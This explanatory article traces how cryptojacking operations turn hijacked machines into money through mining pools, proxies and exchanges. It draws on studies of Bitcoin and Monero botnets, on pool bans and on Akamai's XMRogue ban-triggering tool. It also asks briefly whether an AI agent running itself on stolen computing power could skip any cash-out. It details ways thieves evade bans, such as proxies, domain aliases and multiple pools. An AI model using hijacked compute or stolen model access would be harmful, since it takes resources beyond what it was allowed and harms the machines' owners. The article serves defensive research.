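# Cash-out points in cryptojacking, and what changes when stolen computing power runs an AI agent directly

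## How cryptojackers turn stolen computing power into money

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computers, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. Mining takes a large amount of repetitive arithmetic, which some cryptocurrencies reward with new coins. The thief keeps the coins while the victim pays for the hardware and electricity. Some thieves put a mining script in a web page, and it runs on visitors' machines while the page is open. Others install a mining program on servers and desktop computers, where it runs until someone removes it.

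Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy*, a series of articles from the internet infrastructure company, describes mining as a simple and direct way to make money from a break-in, since the intruder has no ransom to negotiate and no stolen data to sell. But mining yields coins, and most landlords and shops want ordinary money, so the thief still needs to cash out, which means turning what was stolen or mined into money or goods the thief can use. In cryptojacking, cash-out runs through a mining pool, which combines many miners' work and splits the reward among them, and usually through an exchange, which trades coins for other coins or for ordinary money. Pool operators and exchanges can turn customers away, which makes them chokepoints, steps that many thieves must pass through and that a few parties can block.

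Stolen computers can also run AI models, and a thief who wants a model's output for his own use has no coins to sell. Whether he still needs the pool and the exchange depends on what each does.

### Proof of work, pools and shares

A cryptocurrency records its payments in a blockchain, a shared list that grows by one block of transactions at a time. Miners earn coins by solving a computing puzzle called proof of work. A miner adds a number, called the nonce, to the next block's data and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If that number is below a target, the miner can add the block and collect the reward. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. In Akamai's simplified example, the hash is one byte long, with about 255 possible values, and the target is 31, so a miner needs about eight tries on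 average. In Bitcoin the average is 2³² × D tries, where D is the difficulty, which the software adjusts to keep blocks arriving at a steady pace. Checking a winning answer takes only one hash.

Cryptojackers usually mine Monero, a privacy coin that hides the sender, receiver and amount of each transaction. Its designers chose a mining puzzle that runs well on ordinary processors. By contrast, specialised chips long ago made ordinary computers useless for mining Bitcoin. Some other coins use proof of stake, where the chance of adding a block depends on how many coins a participant already holds, so stolen computing power earns nothing there.

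A single machine could in principle mine alone, but Rosenfeld (2011), in *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems*, explains why hardly anyone with modest hardware does. In his example, Bob's computer makes a billion hashes a second when the mining difficulty is 1,690,906 and a block pays 50 bitcoins. Bob finds 0.0119 blocks a day on average, for an expected daily income of about 0.595 bitcoins. But he is paid only when he finds a whole block, so he has a 1.18% chance of receiving anything on a given day and waits about three months on average for his first payment. If he finds nothing in those three months, his expected wait is still another three months.

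Joining a pool makes a miner's income steadier without changing its average, apart from the operator's fee. If the miner supplies a fraction q of the pool's total power, the variance of that income falls to q times what it would be mining alone. With 1% of the pool's power, Bob's variance drops to a hundredth and his standard deviation to a tenth.

The operator splits the reward according to how much work each member did, which members prove by submitting shares, hashes that meet an easier target than the real one. Rosenfeld defines a share as any hash that would have won at a difficulty of 1, which happens about once in 4.3 billion tries. Bob would find about 20,000 shares a day, each worth about 0.00003 bitcoins before the fee. He can't fake them, because the operator checks each one. He also can't keep a winning block for himself, because its data already lists the pool as the recipient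 of the reward, and changing that entry would change the hash, so the block would no longer win. New coins therefore go to the pool operator first, and a cryptojacker, like any other member, depends on the operator to pass them on.

Mining pools pay their members in different ways. Under the proportional method, the operator waits until the pool finds a block, then divides the reward according to the number of shares each member submitted during that round. Under pay-per-share, the operator immediately pays a fixed sum for every share, whether or not the pool finds a block, and charges a higher fee for taking on that risk. Neither calculation depends on who owns the computer that found the share.

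### What Stratum carries

Miners and pools communicate through Stratum, a simple text protocol. Recabarren and Carbunar (2017), in *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol*, recorded 13 days of Stratum traffic between one mining machine and F2Pool, a large pool. The machine first subscribes, describing its capabilities, and the pool's server replies with values the machine needs for its search. The machine then sends an authorisation message with an account name and a password, though pools at the time ignored the password. The server sets a share difficulty low enough for the machine to show regular progress but high enough that thousands of members don't flood the server. Then it sends jobs, each with an identifier and the block data to work on.

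When the machine finds a share, it sends back five items, which Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* lists as the worker name, the job identifier, a timestamp and two counters (the nonce and a second one for when the nonce runs out). The server returns true or false. The submission has no field for a person's name or for proof that the sender has permission to use the machine.

The account name matters most for tracing a thief. Many pools require no registration and use the wallet address for both login and payment, according to Akamai. A wallet is technically a set of secret keys, and its address is the public string to which others send coins. A mining program that connects straight to a pool therefore usually has to contain the address where the thief collects the money.

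### One coin, from a hijacked server to a bank account

When a thief breaks into a server that a company rents from a cloud provider, either the company or the provider can end the theft by cleaning the machine or switching it off. They also have the best view of it, through processor load, running programs, network connections and the bill, but they may not look. Eitzman, Goody and colleagues (2018), in *How the Rise of Cryptocurrencies Is Shaping the Cyber Crime Landscape*, point out that high processor use and high electricity costs are normal in the cloud, so mining can go unnoticed there. Mining is even harder to notice on a home computer. They cite a test in which a computer running a browser miner for 24 hours used 1.212 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a 50-watt bulb would use in that time.

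The thief then installs a mining program, usually one written by someone else. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) found in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* that thieves commonly downloaded a stock open-source miner such as XMRig from a public site like GitHub and ran it with their own settings. The miner itself is legitimate software, but antivirus companies can flag it and hosting sites can delete copies. An analyst who obtains the thief's copy can often read the pool and wallet addresses from it. Some versions mine only when the machine is idle, or slow down when the user opens the task manager.

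Whoever runs the network between the server and the pool can block the connection. Firms keep lists of known pool addresses and scan traffic for readable Stratum messages. Most pools now offer encryption, which defeats the scan, and thieves get around the lists by using their own web addresses that lead to a known pool. Encryption still leaves the timing of the packets visible, and Recabarren and Carbunar could estimate a miner's earnings from that alone.

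Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) build a detector on such patterns in *CryptoCatch*. Their system first classifies encrypted traffic by its rhythm and size, then poses as a miner and contacts the suspected address to check whether it responds like a mining pool. They report an F1-score of 0.99, which combines the share of miners caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and say the second stage brings false alarms below 5%. These results may not hold on a real network, because the team generated most of the mining traffic on its own network and trained the classifier on roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic. Mining is a tiny share of real traffic, so false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms.

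Thieves with many machines tend to add a mining proxy, a server that combines the machines' work so that the pool sees only one miner. According to Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, a pool operator may suspect a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and ban the account once more than around 100 machines use one wallet. A proxy is cheap to run. XMRig, the project behind the mining program, advertises that its proxy handles over 100,000 connections on a $5 virtual machine. The proxy also keeps the wallet address off the victims' computers, so an analyst who examines a hijacked server finds the proxy's address instead. However, the company that hosts the proxy would see connections from many places and could shut it down. Dahan (2025) notes in *Cryptominers’ Anatomy*, a later part of the Akamai series, that the proxy is a single point of failure for the whole operation.

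A pool's operator sees the network address of each connection, its rate of work and the wallet to pay, and can refuse to pay that wallet. Every pool that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil queried also published, for a given wallet, the time of the last share, the current rate of work and the total paid, and some listed each payment. These records reveal Monero income that the coin's own blockchain hides. The operator usually doesn't know who the miner is, and may also be unwilling to act, since the pool takes a fee on every block, whether the work comes from hijacked machines or legitimate ones. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found forum users swapping tips on "friendly" pools that seldom ban anyone.

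A cryptojacker with enough machines can mine alone, without a pool. Monero also has P2Pool, whose members share rewards without an operator. Akamai's researchers had found no malware that used either method. They suspect this is because the thief would have to keep a full Monero node running, which takes effort and might expose him. They also thought cryptojackers unlikely to use NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, because it requires identity checks. These observations cover only malware that one company examined, and they reflect thieves' preferences, so they don't establish what thieves could do if pools became hostile.

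Once the mining pool has paid, whoever holds the wallet's keys controls the coins, and nobody else can freeze them there. Anyone can follow Bitcoin payments onward because the ledger is public, though it shows addresses and not names. Monero's ledger does not let outsiders follow payments this way.

A name most often appears at the exchange. Customers cashing out normally have to pass identity checks and say where to send the money, so the exchange can link a deposit of coins to a person and a bank account. It can also freeze the balance and answer police requests. Akamai similarly notes that investigators most often identify Bitcoin users where funds enter or leave the network. The bank then sees a transfer from an exchange to a named customer, and can ask about it or block it.

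A thief can avoid exchanges by spending the coins directly. Eitzman and colleagues describe a seller on an underground forum who offered a mining tool for €200 and accepted Monero and other coins. Exchanges are therefore an incomplete chokepoint, but a thief who avoids them can buy only what people will sell for coins.

Mining pools and exchanges have different weaknesses as chokepoints. Akamai lists dozens of pools for just three coins, so a thief whose wallet is banned from one can try another. Exchanges have better information, but only about thieves who want ordinary money. Still, either can act against a thief without finding the hijacked machines, whereas a server's owner can protect only that server.

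### Inference, and the claim that it needs no cash-out

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as the next words of a text. It requires the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. There can be billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model.

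A thief can copy published weights onto a hijacked machine and run the model there. The machine's owner bears the cost, and no AI company receives the thief's requests or can cut him off. A different crime is to steal an API key, the secret string that lets a program use a paid online service at the key owner's expense. The model then runs on the provider's computers, and the provider handles every request and can cancel the key. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's access to an AI model, or their model server, without permission. It covers stolen keys and also cases where the thief uses a model the victim has already set up.

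Akamai notes that many mining algorithms run on graphics processors, the chips AI depends on, and so expects AI infrastructure to attract cryptojackers. But many computers worth hijacking to mine Monero can't run a large model. Each hash is computed independently, so a thief can spread mining over thousands of unrelated laptops. A model has to fit in the memory of one machine, or of several with fast links between them, and 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

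A hash below the target has value only because a pool or a network will pay for it, but a thief who runs a model on stolen computing power can use its output, such as a working program or a persuasive fraudulent email, as it stands. Direct use means using stolen computing power for the thief's own work instead of turning it into money first. The claim to be tested is that a thief who does this can stop after the first step in the chain, the hijacked machine, and never deal with a pool or an exchange. The same would be true of an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, if the agent used the stolen power to run itself.

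A thief who only wants to use stolen computing power has, almost by definition, no need to cash out, but it is harder to say how many real thefts fit that description. Someone who steals access to a model and sells it to others needs customers and a way to take their money. An operation may also have to pay for things that hijacked machines can't supply, such as a web domain. And many thieves want the output in order to make money with it. One who uses a model on a hijacked server to write extortion letters still has to collect the ransom, which again involves a wallet, an exchange and a bank.

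## Bitcoin-mining botnets, 2011 to 2013: payments anyone could trace

The earliest cryptojackers mined Bitcoin, and Bitcoin's public ledger recorded every payment they received. Analysts first saw Bitcoin-mining malware in June 2011. By mid-2012 the operators of ZeroAccess, one of the largest botnets of the time, were both mining coins and committing click fraud, in which hijacked computers click on online adverts so that advertisers pay for fake visits. Mining suited them because it used processor time that their other schemes left idle.

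*Botcoin* (2014), by Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, was the first large-scale study of these botnets. It drew on more than 2,000 malicious programs and ten botnets. Huang's 2017 dissertation, *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities of Actors*, reprinted the paper in full. To learn who was mining, how, and how much money they made, the team needed to identify the thieves' wallets.

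### From the malware to the wallet

The researchers ran malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated computer where analysts can safely watch what a program does, and also used records from public and private sandboxes. They looked for messages in getwork, an older protocol than Stratum that miners used to request work from pools, and then for the thief's login. Many thieves wrapped a stock mining program in a script, so the pool's name and the thief's user name appeared in the command that started it. In other cases, the researchers read the user name from getwork traffic, which carried it in an encoding that anyone can reverse. BMControl's malware fetched its logins from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. When its operator began disguising them more carefully, the researchers let the malware decode them and copied the result from the computer's memory.

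How much the researchers could learn from a login depended on the pool. Members of Eligius, a public pool, could use a wallet address as their user name, and the pool published each member's rate of work and earnings. Most other pools asked members to register a name and kept the wallet address private, so the researchers had to ask the operators. Some operators shared the address or the total paid, but only for accounts they already believed were botnets. The study therefore probably overrepresents thieves whom a pool had noticed.

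About 74% of the samples connected to well-known public pools. The other 26% connected to servers that Huang and colleagues didn't recognise, some of which turned out to be proxies. To identify the pool behind a suspected proxy, they registered accounts at several large pools and tried each user name on the server, along with an invented name. A proxy that only passes messages along accepts just the name registered at the pool behind it. They found that domain-crawlers.com was forwarding its connections to 50 BTC, a public pool.

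A second test matched blocks to the pools that found them. Each block begins with a coinbase, the entry that creates the reward, and a pool alters it slightly for every request so that no two miners repeat the same search. For three weeks the researchers asked every known pool for work several times a second and saved the replies. Whenever a new block appeared on the ledger, they made small changes to its coinbase until it matched a saved reply or they ran out of options. A match showed which pool had probably found the block. Several blocks matched work from both 50 BTC and domain-crawlers.com, which confirmed the result of the login test. The method works only on pools whose coinbases vary little.

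The person behind Fareit, a botnet first used to steal passwords, ran his own server and connected it to Bitcoin's P2Pool, so the researchers had no pool operator to ask. They searched the ledger for a wallet whose P2Pool payments began on 9 April 2013, the day the malware started mining, and came at a rate consistent with the server's published speed. They found one, which had received at least 265 bitcoins by November.

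### Reading the ledger

Once the researchers had a wallet address, the harder task was to tell which of its payments came from mining, since a botnet operator may also sell spam or stolen passwords for bitcoins. Huang and colleagues relied on the ways five large pools paid their members. Deepbit, for instance, always paid from the same address. The researchers counted only payments they could recognise as coming from a pool, so their totals are a lower bound.

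The researchers also had to work out which addresses belonged to the same person. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender has to sign for each one, so one person probably controls them all. This rule fails for CoinJoin, a technique in which strangers combine their payments into one, but it was good enough to show that seemingly unrelated malware samples all belonged to BMControl. The researchers reported income to these linked addresses separately because some of it might have come from other business.

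The table below shows their results for the three best-documented botnets. Dollar values use the exchange rate on the day of each payment, and the last two columns cover only coins that went directly from the mining wallet to an exchange.

| Botnet | Active period | Bitcoins mined | Value when paid | Share sent straight to an exchange | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess | Dec 2011 to Nov 2013 | 486 | $8,291 | over 90% | about a week |
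| BMControl | May 2012 to May 2013 | 3,097 | $46,301 | about 30% | about two weeks |
| FeodalCash | May to Nov 2013 | 168 | $15,941 | over 60% | under five days |

The ZeroAccess figure covers only the version that mined directly at Eligius, so the botnet's real income was probably higher. FeodalCash earned about a third as many bitcoins as ZeroAccess but nearly twice as many dollars, because it mined later, when each coin was worth more.

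In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues put the total at about 4,000 bitcoins in two years. The paper's total, the sum of the rows with measured earnings, is about 4,500 bitcoins, worth $118,000. That sum excludes DLoad.asia, an early operation whose earnings one pool operator guessed at 10,000 bitcoins or more, when a bitcoin was worth about a dollar. Even with DLoad.asia included, the earnings were small compared with the millions of dollars that researchers had estimated for spam and click fraud.

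### What pools, exchanges and police did

Many of the thieves mined openly in public pools, according to *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin*, UC San Diego's news release on the study. The researchers had expected them to hide behind proxies, because many machines mining on one account reveal a botnet. ZeroAccess's operators used proxies at first but later connected directly to Eligius, a public pool. BMControl and FeodalCash also mined there, so one pool was paying all three.

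Huang and colleagues write that most pool operators would ban a botnet's account once they found it. But operators rarely exposed botnets publicly, because they feared retaliation. When one operator blocked the account of a botnet called HitmanUK, its owner responded with a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic that overwhelms a server. The attack shut every member out of the pool for several hours, and the operator restored the account. The researchers traced only 4 bitcoins, or $362, to HitmanUK's wallet. A botnet that earns its owner almost nothing can therefore still do serious damage to a pool that bans it, while rival pools are unharmed.

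Another operator told the researchers that an account called Zenica had connected from more than 312,000 internet addresses and received about 170 bitcoins in three months. Bans may have worked in other cases. A small botnet that targeted computer gamers earned less after mid-June 2013, possibly because its pool or antivirus companies cracked down on it, but the researchers couldn't confirm either cause.

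Exchanges were the other chokepoint. The news release reports that most botnet managers moved their coins to exchanges within days, which Kirill Levchenko, one of the paper's lead authors, took as a sign that they weren't Bitcoin enthusiasts. That holds for most of the botnets, but BMControl brought in over four-fifths of the bitcoins mined by the three in the table, and the researchers could trace only about 30% of its income to an exchange. The rest may have reached exchanges through other wallets, which they didn't trace. They also couldn't tell when, or whether, the thieves sold the coins for ordinary money, since exchanges often held customers' coins as a bank holds deposits.

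Police could still have followed the trail by asking an exchange who owned the account that received a botnet's coins, and asking a pool which computers had mined them. BTC-e took most of ZeroAccess's traced coins, while BMControl's went mainly to Bitcoin-24 and FeodalCash's to WebMoney, so for each botnet there was one obvious business to ask. The study doesn't establish whether these businesses knew their customers' real names. Alex Snoeren, who co-wrote the study, compared prosecuting botnet owners for illegal mining to the case against Al Capone, the American gangster who went to prison for tax evasion. A prosecutor might be able to prove illegal mining more easily than a botnet owner's other crimes.

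There were also leads to FeodalCash outside the ledger. Krebs on Security (2013), journalist Brian Krebs's site, described it as an affiliate scheme that paid people to install its mining program on as many computers as they could. A source with access to its database had obtained a list of 238 affiliates and their wallets. Krebs traced the scheme to two men, apparently in Ukraine, and found a notice, with a map, inviting affiliates to meet that same evening at a pub in Kharkiv.

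Huang and colleagues report no arrests connected to any of the ten botnets, and no case of an exchange freezing a botnet's account. Police did catch at least one person who had mined bitcoins with a botnet. In *Datenveränderung* (2017), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) found a man guilty of 327,379 counts of altering data, among other offences, and capped the forfeiture of 1,730 bitcoins at a value of €432,500.

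Taking the coins proved harder. According to Inquirer Technology's *Police seize $60 million of bitcoin! Now, where's the password?* (2021), prosecutors in the Bavarian town of Kempten held more than 1,700 bitcoins that they couldn't spend, because the man they had convicted never gave them the password. The town and the number of coins suggest that this was the same case. The man had already served his sentence, and the coins were by then worth over €50 million. If he had kept them in an account at an exchange, the exchange could have handed them over.

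### Why the income fell

Mining became much less profitable during these two years, even though the price of a bitcoin rose from about $10 to about $1,000. Huang and colleagues show BMControl's income falling from about $300 to about $30 a day. Losing machines could explain part of that drop, but they also show that the income from a single computer running at constant speed fell even more sharply, from 20 cents to 0.2 cents a day.

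The cause was competition from specialised mining chips. The dissertation includes a formula for what a machine earns, which in slightly different notation is:

income per day = 86,400 × h × b × p

Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, h is the machine's speed in millions of hashes per second, b is the average number of bitcoins earned per million hashes, and p is the price of a bitcoin. The thief can raise his total only by hijacking more or faster machines. He can't control p or b, and b shrinks as other people add computing power and the difficulty rises.

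On 30 November 2013, b, the expected number of bitcoins earned per million hashes, was 8.22 × 10⁻¹², and the price of a bitcoin was slightly over $1,100. A cheap PC running at 4 million hashes a second therefore earned about 0.3 cents a day, and 10,000 of them earned about $31. With a reward of 25 bitcoins per block, that value of b implies a difficulty of about 708 million. This is more than 400 times the difficulty in Rosenfeld's example of Bob, who would also have received twice as many bitcoins per block. By then one specialised system could make 13 trillion hashes a second, the same as 1.3 million hijacked PCs running at 10 million each.

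No action by a pool had an effect on this scale, but pool operators had barely tried, so the figures don't show what a firm, coordinated ban would have done. Difficulty may not have been the thieves' only concern, either. In a talk at the Virus Bulletin security conference, Wyke (2013) said that ZeroAccess's operators switched off their mining program before the price boom of early 2013, switched it back on when a bitcoin neared $100, and switched it off again a month later. He listed possible reasons, including an unstable currency, unwanted attention and trouble cashing out.

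Falling returns also affect a thief differently from an honest miner. Huang and colleagues estimated that the computers in the ZeroAccess botnet used about $19,700 worth of electricity to mine roughly $8,000 worth of coins. An honest miner would have stopped, but the botnet's victims paid for the electricity. A thief only has to cover the cost of getting and running the botnet, and hijacked PCs in Asia sold for $5 to $10 per thousand. Through most of 2012 and early 2013, one of these PCs could earn more than a cent a day, enough to justify building a botnet just for mining. After that, the researchers expected mining to remain worthwhile mainly for large botnets that already made money in other ways.

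Botnet owners could also switch from Bitcoin to Litecoin, a close copy with a different mining puzzle, scrypt, which specialised chips did not yet dominate. They needed only a different mining program and a different pool. BMControl's owner made the switch, and the pool's administrators told the researchers that the botnet had earned 453 litecoins, worth about $900, between April and August 2013. Another botnet received 6,700 litecoins, mostly between December 2012 and March 2013. New user names in Litecoin-mining malware became noticeably more common from April 2013, around the time mining Bitcoin on ordinary computers stopped paying well.

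Researchers concluded that the choice of coin hardly matters, because thieves can make money from stolen computing power as long as some coin still rewards mining on ordinary machines. Rising difficulty therefore limited how long any one coin was worth mining, and cryptojackers then switched to another. Litecoin's ledger was as public as Bitcoin's, but many of them moved next to Monero.

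## Monero botnets and mining pools: banned wallets and deliberately triggered bans

Because Monero's ledger hides payments, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the pools' records to measure how much Monero had been mined with malware. They started from about 4.5 million files that antivirus services and security firms had collected between 2007 and early 2019, and kept about 1.2 million that belonged to mining operations. With few exceptions, a file counted only if at least ten antivirus products flagged it as malicious. This rule helped keep out legitimate mining software, but it probably also excluded some real malware.

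The researchers extracted wallet addresses from these files and queried the main pools about each one. They then linked any two files that shared a wallet, a download server, a proxy or a common installer, and treated each group of linked files as one campaign. They excluded 14 wallets belonging to developers of mining programs. Some of these programs spend a few per cent of their time mining for their developers, so including those wallets would have merged many unrelated thieves into a single campaign. A campaign could still combine several people who rented the same servers, or cover only part of one person's business.

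"A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem" found payments to 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had mined about 741,000 monero, or 4.37% of all the coins then in circulation. These coins were worth roughly $58 million when the pools paid them out, nearly 500 times the measured income of the earlier Bitcoin botnets. The dollar figures depend heavily on timing. One campaign mined 32,886 monero worth $53,000, while another mined 22,520 later, when they were worth about $5 million. The total is incomplete because the MinerGate pool published nothing about its members' earnings, and the malware contained 4,980 different email logins for it.

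About 90% of the campaigns earned less than 100 monero each, while the ten largest took 60% of the total. Three pools (crypto-pool, dwarfpool and minexmr) paid out about 92% of the coins, so their operators could in principle have cut off most of the income.

### Freebuf and USA-138

The largest campaign had mined 163,756 monero (about $20 million) since June 2016, more than a fifth of all the monero the researchers found. They named it Freebuf after xt.freebuf.info, a web address in its malware that led to the minexmr pool. Its operator used seven wallets and mined at several pools at once until April 2018, then only at minexmr.

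In September 2018 the researchers reported the wallets to the largest pools, with evidence from antivirus scans, and in October minexmr banned two of the wallets. One pool operator told the researchers that miners had connected from 5,352 internet addresses for one wallet and 8,099 for the other. The number of machines may differ, because a home computer's address can change and all the computers in an office can share one, but an honest hobbyist would not connect from thousands of addresses.

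The two wallets had mined 362.6 and 1,283.7 monero, together about 1% of the campaign's total. Coins that the pool had already paid could not be recovered through the ban, and Freebuf's operator moved his miners to ppxmr, a pool he had used before April. Payments to the campaign then shrank almost to nothing, although it was still active in April 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil attribute the fall to the ban together with a change to Monero's proof of work on 18 October 2018. Both happened in the same month, so their effects can't be separated using the payment records.

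A smaller campaign, USA-138, had mined between 6,709 and 7,242 monero (the paper gives both totals). Its operator used no proxies, and miners for its busiest wallet connected to minexmr from over 13,000 internet addresses. The researchers reported this campaign too. After minexmr banned the wallet, the operator returned to crypto-pool, and he kept earning after the October change to the proof of work. The researchers had sent their reports to the largest pools. By their figures, crypto-pool had paid more monero to malware than any other pool, and it was still paying USA-138 at the end of the year.

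USA-138 therefore survived both a ban and a new mining puzzle, while Freebuf nearly stopped. One possible explanation is that a new puzzle takes a thief more work to handle than a ban. After a ban, he can send the same machines to another pool, sometimes without touching them, but a new puzzle requires a new mining program on every machine. USA-138's operator kept his machines up to date, and Freebuf's may not have. Two campaigns are too few to confirm this.

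### Why a ban cost so little

Some pools refused to ban wallets even when the researchers showed that they came from malware. Others cooperated cautiously. Minexmr, which the researchers call remarkably cooperative, blocked a wallet only if many machines had connected to it. As far as the researchers could tell, every pool that acted on their reports relied only on this number, not on evidence from the malware itself. Pools have some reason to be careful, because anyone can write a stranger's wallet address into a malicious program and then report it.

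Counting connections is a poor test for botnets because it misses any thief who uses a proxy. Yet the researchers found proxies in only 3% of the Monero campaigns, including three of the 15 that earned more than 10,000 monero. They also observed that pools did not look for botnets on their own initiative, so many thieves with thousands of machines on one wallet probably saw no need to hide them. Users of underground forums recommended keeping a botnet below 2,000 machines or adding a proxy, and some offered places in private pools that would not ban anyone for having many connections.

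About half of the campaigns also used more than one pool, so some income continued if one pool banned a wallet. Among the 68 campaigns that earned over 1,000 monero, the share was at most 90%, because the paper reports that seven of them used only one pool. The paper's figure of 97% must therefore be wrong. Some thieves responded to bans by creating new wallets, which cost nothing.

A domain alias makes the move even easier. The domain name system translates names such as xt.freebuf.info into the numerical addresses that computers use. The owner of a name can make it an alias of another, so that computers looking up the first name receive the address of the second. Thieves use aliases to get around lists of known pools. The researchers found 215 such aliases, 176 of them for minexmr. Only 1.1% of campaigns used one, but four of the 15 largest did.

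An alias also lets the thief redirect every hijacked machine at once by editing a single entry. Freebuf's operator did something similar with a second name, x.alibuf.com, which had pointed to both minexmr and crypto-pool. But an alias leaves the pool's numerical address unchanged, so a company can still stop the miner by blocking connections to that address. Investigators can also use aliases as leads, as the researchers did to link much of Freebuf.

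Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil conclude that reporting wallets is important but ineffective, because it requires all the main pools to cooperate. They did not observe all of those pools banning a wallet at once, so the evidence shows only that bans by individual pools failed.

### Did changes to the proof of work stop the botnets?

A change to Monero's mining puzzle affects every pool on the same day. The developers changed the puzzle on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019 to stop manufacturers from building specialised chips for it. After each change, outdated mining programs computed the wrong hashes, so pools rejected their shares. Honest miners only had to download the new version, but thieves had to update every hijacked machine. Thieves who had used a pay-per-install service, which charges for putting a customer's software on other people's computers, had to pay for it again.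 Some underground sellers included updates in their packages, which reduced the cost.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns ceased at the three changes, and suggest frequent changes as a countermeasure. These figures are cumulative. Each is the share of all 2,235 campaigns in the study that showed no activity after that date, so a campaign that had ended in 2015 counts as stopped at all three. The figures therefore don't measure what share of the campaigns then running each change stopped.

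| Date of change | Campaigns active afterwards | Share of all campaigns with no later activity | Drop since the previous change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2018 | 27.6% (about 617) | 72.4% | unknown |
| 18 October 2018 | 10.7% (about 239) | 89.3% | 61% |
| 9 March 2019 | 3.5% (about 78) | 96.5% | 67% |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Of the campaigns active after the April change, 61% had no activity after the October change, and 67% of the rest had none after the March change. The first drop can't be calculated because the paper doesn't give the number of campaigns active just before April 2018.

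Even these smaller drops include campaigns that would have ended anyway, since about 63% of all campaigns lasted less than a year. At a steady rate matching that figure, about 41% of campaigns would end in the six and a half months between the first two changes, and about 32% in the five months between the second and third. The observed drops of 61% and 67% are much larger, which suggests that the changes stopped some campaigns.

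The comparison is rough. The 63% includes campaigns that the changes may have cut short and others that began less than a year before the study ended. The March figure is probably too high, because the researchers collected their last data in April 2019 and acknowledge that some thieves may not have updated their miners by then.

Of the ten largest campaigns, five ended in April 2018, the month of the first change, and a sixth ended in May. Campaigns that had run for one and a half to four years are unlikely to have stopped together by chance. But three of the five had received coins worth less than $2 each on average when paid, so they had mined nearly all of them years earlier, before the price rose. By 2018 they were probably running on only a few forgotten machines. The other two are stronger evidence because they earned about $8 million and $2 million, mostly from later, more valuable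 coins. Two more of the top ten ended in February 2019, just before the third change, so that change can't have been the cause.

The researchers say that changes to the mining puzzle can discourage new campaigns but do not dismantle established ones. Even the effect on new campaigns is uncertain, because almost half of the campaigns in their data began in 2018, although some may have started before April. A new puzzle doesn't necessarily help the victim either, because an outdated miner earns the thief nothing but keeps using the victim's processor and electricity until someone removes it.

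Monero's developers gave up regular changes soon afterwards. In 2019 CoinDesk's *Inside Monero's 'Last Ditch Effort' to Block Crypto Mining ASICs* quoted Justin Ehrenhofer, a contributor to the project, as saying that manufacturers could have a new chip in production in about a month, leaving enough time to profit before the next change. On 30 November 2019 the network moved to RandomX, a puzzle designed to run best on ordinary processors. Spagni (2019) announced it as a long-term algorithm in *Monero v0.15 Release Engineering*.

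A post on the project's website, Monero (2020), describes the three earlier changes as a stopgap and says that the developers planned no more for the foreseeable future. It adds that the wider six-monthly upgrade schedule had become untenable as more wallets, exchanges and other services depended on the coin. Frequent changes to stop botnets would have burdened these services in the same way. Monero Documentation's *Monero Technical Specification* still listed RandomX as the latest puzzle in January 2025.

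RandomX did make some machines less useful to thieves. Its documentation, in a copy hosted by another cryptocurrency project, Hush, says that efficient mining needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which rules out many of the cameras, routers and similar devices in some botnets. It also says that RandomX makes mining malware much easier to detect. These are the developers' own claims, and ordinary servers have enough memory for it. Botnets continued to mine. The Hacker News (2026) reported in October that malware called PoeLLM had infected more than 3,400 servers for a mining botnet.

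Specialised machines eventually returned as well. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* reports that the developers have released a second version of RandomX in response to a Chinese manufacturer's efforts to beat the first. Switching to it requires every miner to update again, as in 2018, but a single switch does not establish a regular schedule.

### Triggering the ban from outside

By 2025 defenders still had only two options against a mining botnet, both slow. They could ask a pool to ban the thief or ask other companies to shut down his servers. Akamai's researchers found a way to trigger a ban without asking the pool's operator, by using the rules that pools have to protect themselves. Checking shares is among the heaviest tasks for a pool's server, and a flood of invalid shares could overload it. Most pools therefore penalise a miner who sends them, usually by temporarily banning the internet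 address they came from. Even an operator who ignores reports about botnets has an interest in enforcing this rule.

Since a proxy sends all of a thief's shares from one address, anyone who can pass invalid shares through it can get that address banned and interrupt the whole operation. The researchers wrote a tool called XMRogue to do this, in several steps:

1. XMRogue logs in to the proxy as if it were another hijacked machine. This is usually easy because the proxy doesn't ask for a secret, and the common XMRig software uses the letter "x" as a miner's default name.
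2. The proxy replies with a job, which includes an identifier for the miner, an identifier for the job and a value that keeps each miner's search separate from the others.
3. XMRogue returns a false result with those three items filled in correctly. XMRig's proxy checks the separating value and whether the claimed hash meets the target, so XMRogue has to invent a result that passes both tests.
4. The proxy forwards the false result to the pool under the thief's own wallet. The pool finds that the hash is wrong, and after several such shares in a row it bans the proxy.

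The thief could make his proxy recompute each hash before forwarding it, but the proxy would then have to do the same heavy work that pool operators complain about. A proxy is cheap to run because it does almost none of that work.

Akamai tested XMRogue on a campaign that had been running for six years. The campaign's central proxy was sending about 3.3 million hashes a second to Nanopool, a public pool, and the rate fell to zero after the ban. Akamai estimated that the proxy earned about $3 an hour, or $26,000 a year. That is plausible given figures from WhatToMine, a website that calculates mining income. In April 2026 it listed revenue of about $33 a day for a million hashes a second, which would come to roughly $40,000 a year for this proxy. The site also lists Bitmain's Antminer X9, a specialised mining machine, at a million hashes a second, so three or four of them would match the combined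 hash rate of all the computers behind the proxy.

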